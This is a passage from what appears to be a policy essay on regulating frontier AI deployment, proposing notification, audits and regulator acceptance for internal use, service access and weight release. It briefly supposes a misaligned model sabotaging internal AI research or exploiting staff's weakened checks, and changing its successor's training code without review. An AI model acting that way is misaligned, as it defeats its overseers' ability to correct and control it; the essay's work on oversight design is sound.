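| Internal deployment | Notification, with acceptance only for the most dangerous permissions | Auditors inside the company, and a regulator that can stop a use |
| Public access through a service | An assessor's opinion that the developer must wait for and answer; acceptance for the riskiest models | Monitoring, with power to restrict or withdraw the model |
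| Release of weights | Acceptance, if the model could be seriously dangerous without its safeguards | Very little, so the decision has to come first |

#### Internal deployment

A review just before public release comes too late for internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that developers use for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data and testing other models. A misaligned model with this access could carry out the kinds of sabotage that METR's first two reviews considered.

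*Lessons from External Review* describes how such harm might build up without any hostile model. Staff could rely on AI so heavily that their own checks decline, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Reviewing each model separately might miss this, because the damage develops in the organisation between one model and the next.

Developers change internal models far too often for a regulator to accept every version, and the delays would do serious harm. A more sensible arrangement would let developers handle ordinary changes themselves, as nuclear operators do, and set hold points for a few permissions. For example, a developer might need the regulator's acceptance before giving a model permission to change its successor's training code without human review.

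Auditors would need regular information to know when a developer was approaching such a point. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They also want developers to report scores on tests of AI research ability after every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. The public could get summaries, and auditors and regulators could get the sensitive details.

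The main objection is that regulators know very little about internal use, so they may choose the wrong hold points. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect developers have hardly any internal rules. This is a reason to start with notification and audits, and to add hold points as regulators learn from the reports which permissions matter most.

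#### Public access through a service

A developer can correct a model it runs as a service more easily than one whose weights it has released, so advice and opinions are more likely to be enough for a service. If the developer can withdraw a dangerous AI model quickly enough to avoid half the loss, the gain from a binding review in the illustrative model falls from about +10 to about −8. But withdrawal can't take back a weapon recipe that a user has already saved, and the developer may not notice that the user has one.

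For most models, the law could require the developer to get an auditor's opinion before release and to answer any serious objection publicly. Having to wait for the opinion deals with the problem of silence, but the developer could still overrule it. A regulator could delay the release if the auditor needed more time or if the developer's answer was poor. In the invented case, the developer might get a favourable opinion on the chat version, release it on 1 June, and then seek a new opinion before adding tools.

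Regulator acceptance would begin when the developer could no longer argue that its model was unable to cause catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to reach this point if abilities keep growing. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, with less established methods and more at stake. This trigger is clearer than a general sense that risks have grown, but an auditor should decide when the developer has reached it. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows how much wishful thinking could affect a developer's judgment of its model's limits.

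Acceptance would start just as the evidence became harder to judge, so a regulator with no experience from the earlier stage would start with the hardest cases. Officials should therefore take part in the audits before they have to make binding decisions. They could also accept access for a small group of customers first and use the results when deciding on wider release.

#### Release of weights

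The argument for regulator acceptance is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that could cause catastrophic harm. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, remove its safeguards and keep a copy even if the developer later withdraws them. A recall or advice issued after publication would come too late to prevent this.

The review would have to focus on what someone could do with the model if they wanted to misuse it. Brundage and colleagues suggest testing versions without safeguards to find the worst case if the safeguards fail. For published weights, the regulator should treat that worst case as a normal case. It should also ask what the model could do after further training and with new tools, because the developer won't control either.

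Not every set of weights needs the regulator's acceptance before publication. Many models add little danger to what people can already download, and open models let researchers examine AI without asking a company's permission. The regulator could clear most models with a simple check of their abilities. The developer of a more capable model could offer it as a service for several months before asking to publish the weights. Waiting would then do less harm, because customers would get much of the benefit while the regulator watched how people used and misused the model.

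A national regulator still can't stop people from downloading a similar model published abroad. If such a model appears while the regulator is deciding, refusing the domestic model would achieve much less and would mostly hurt its developer. Belfield proposes an international agency to check countries' rules, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. Such an agreement could take years or decades to reach, and it would do nothing about weights people have already copied.
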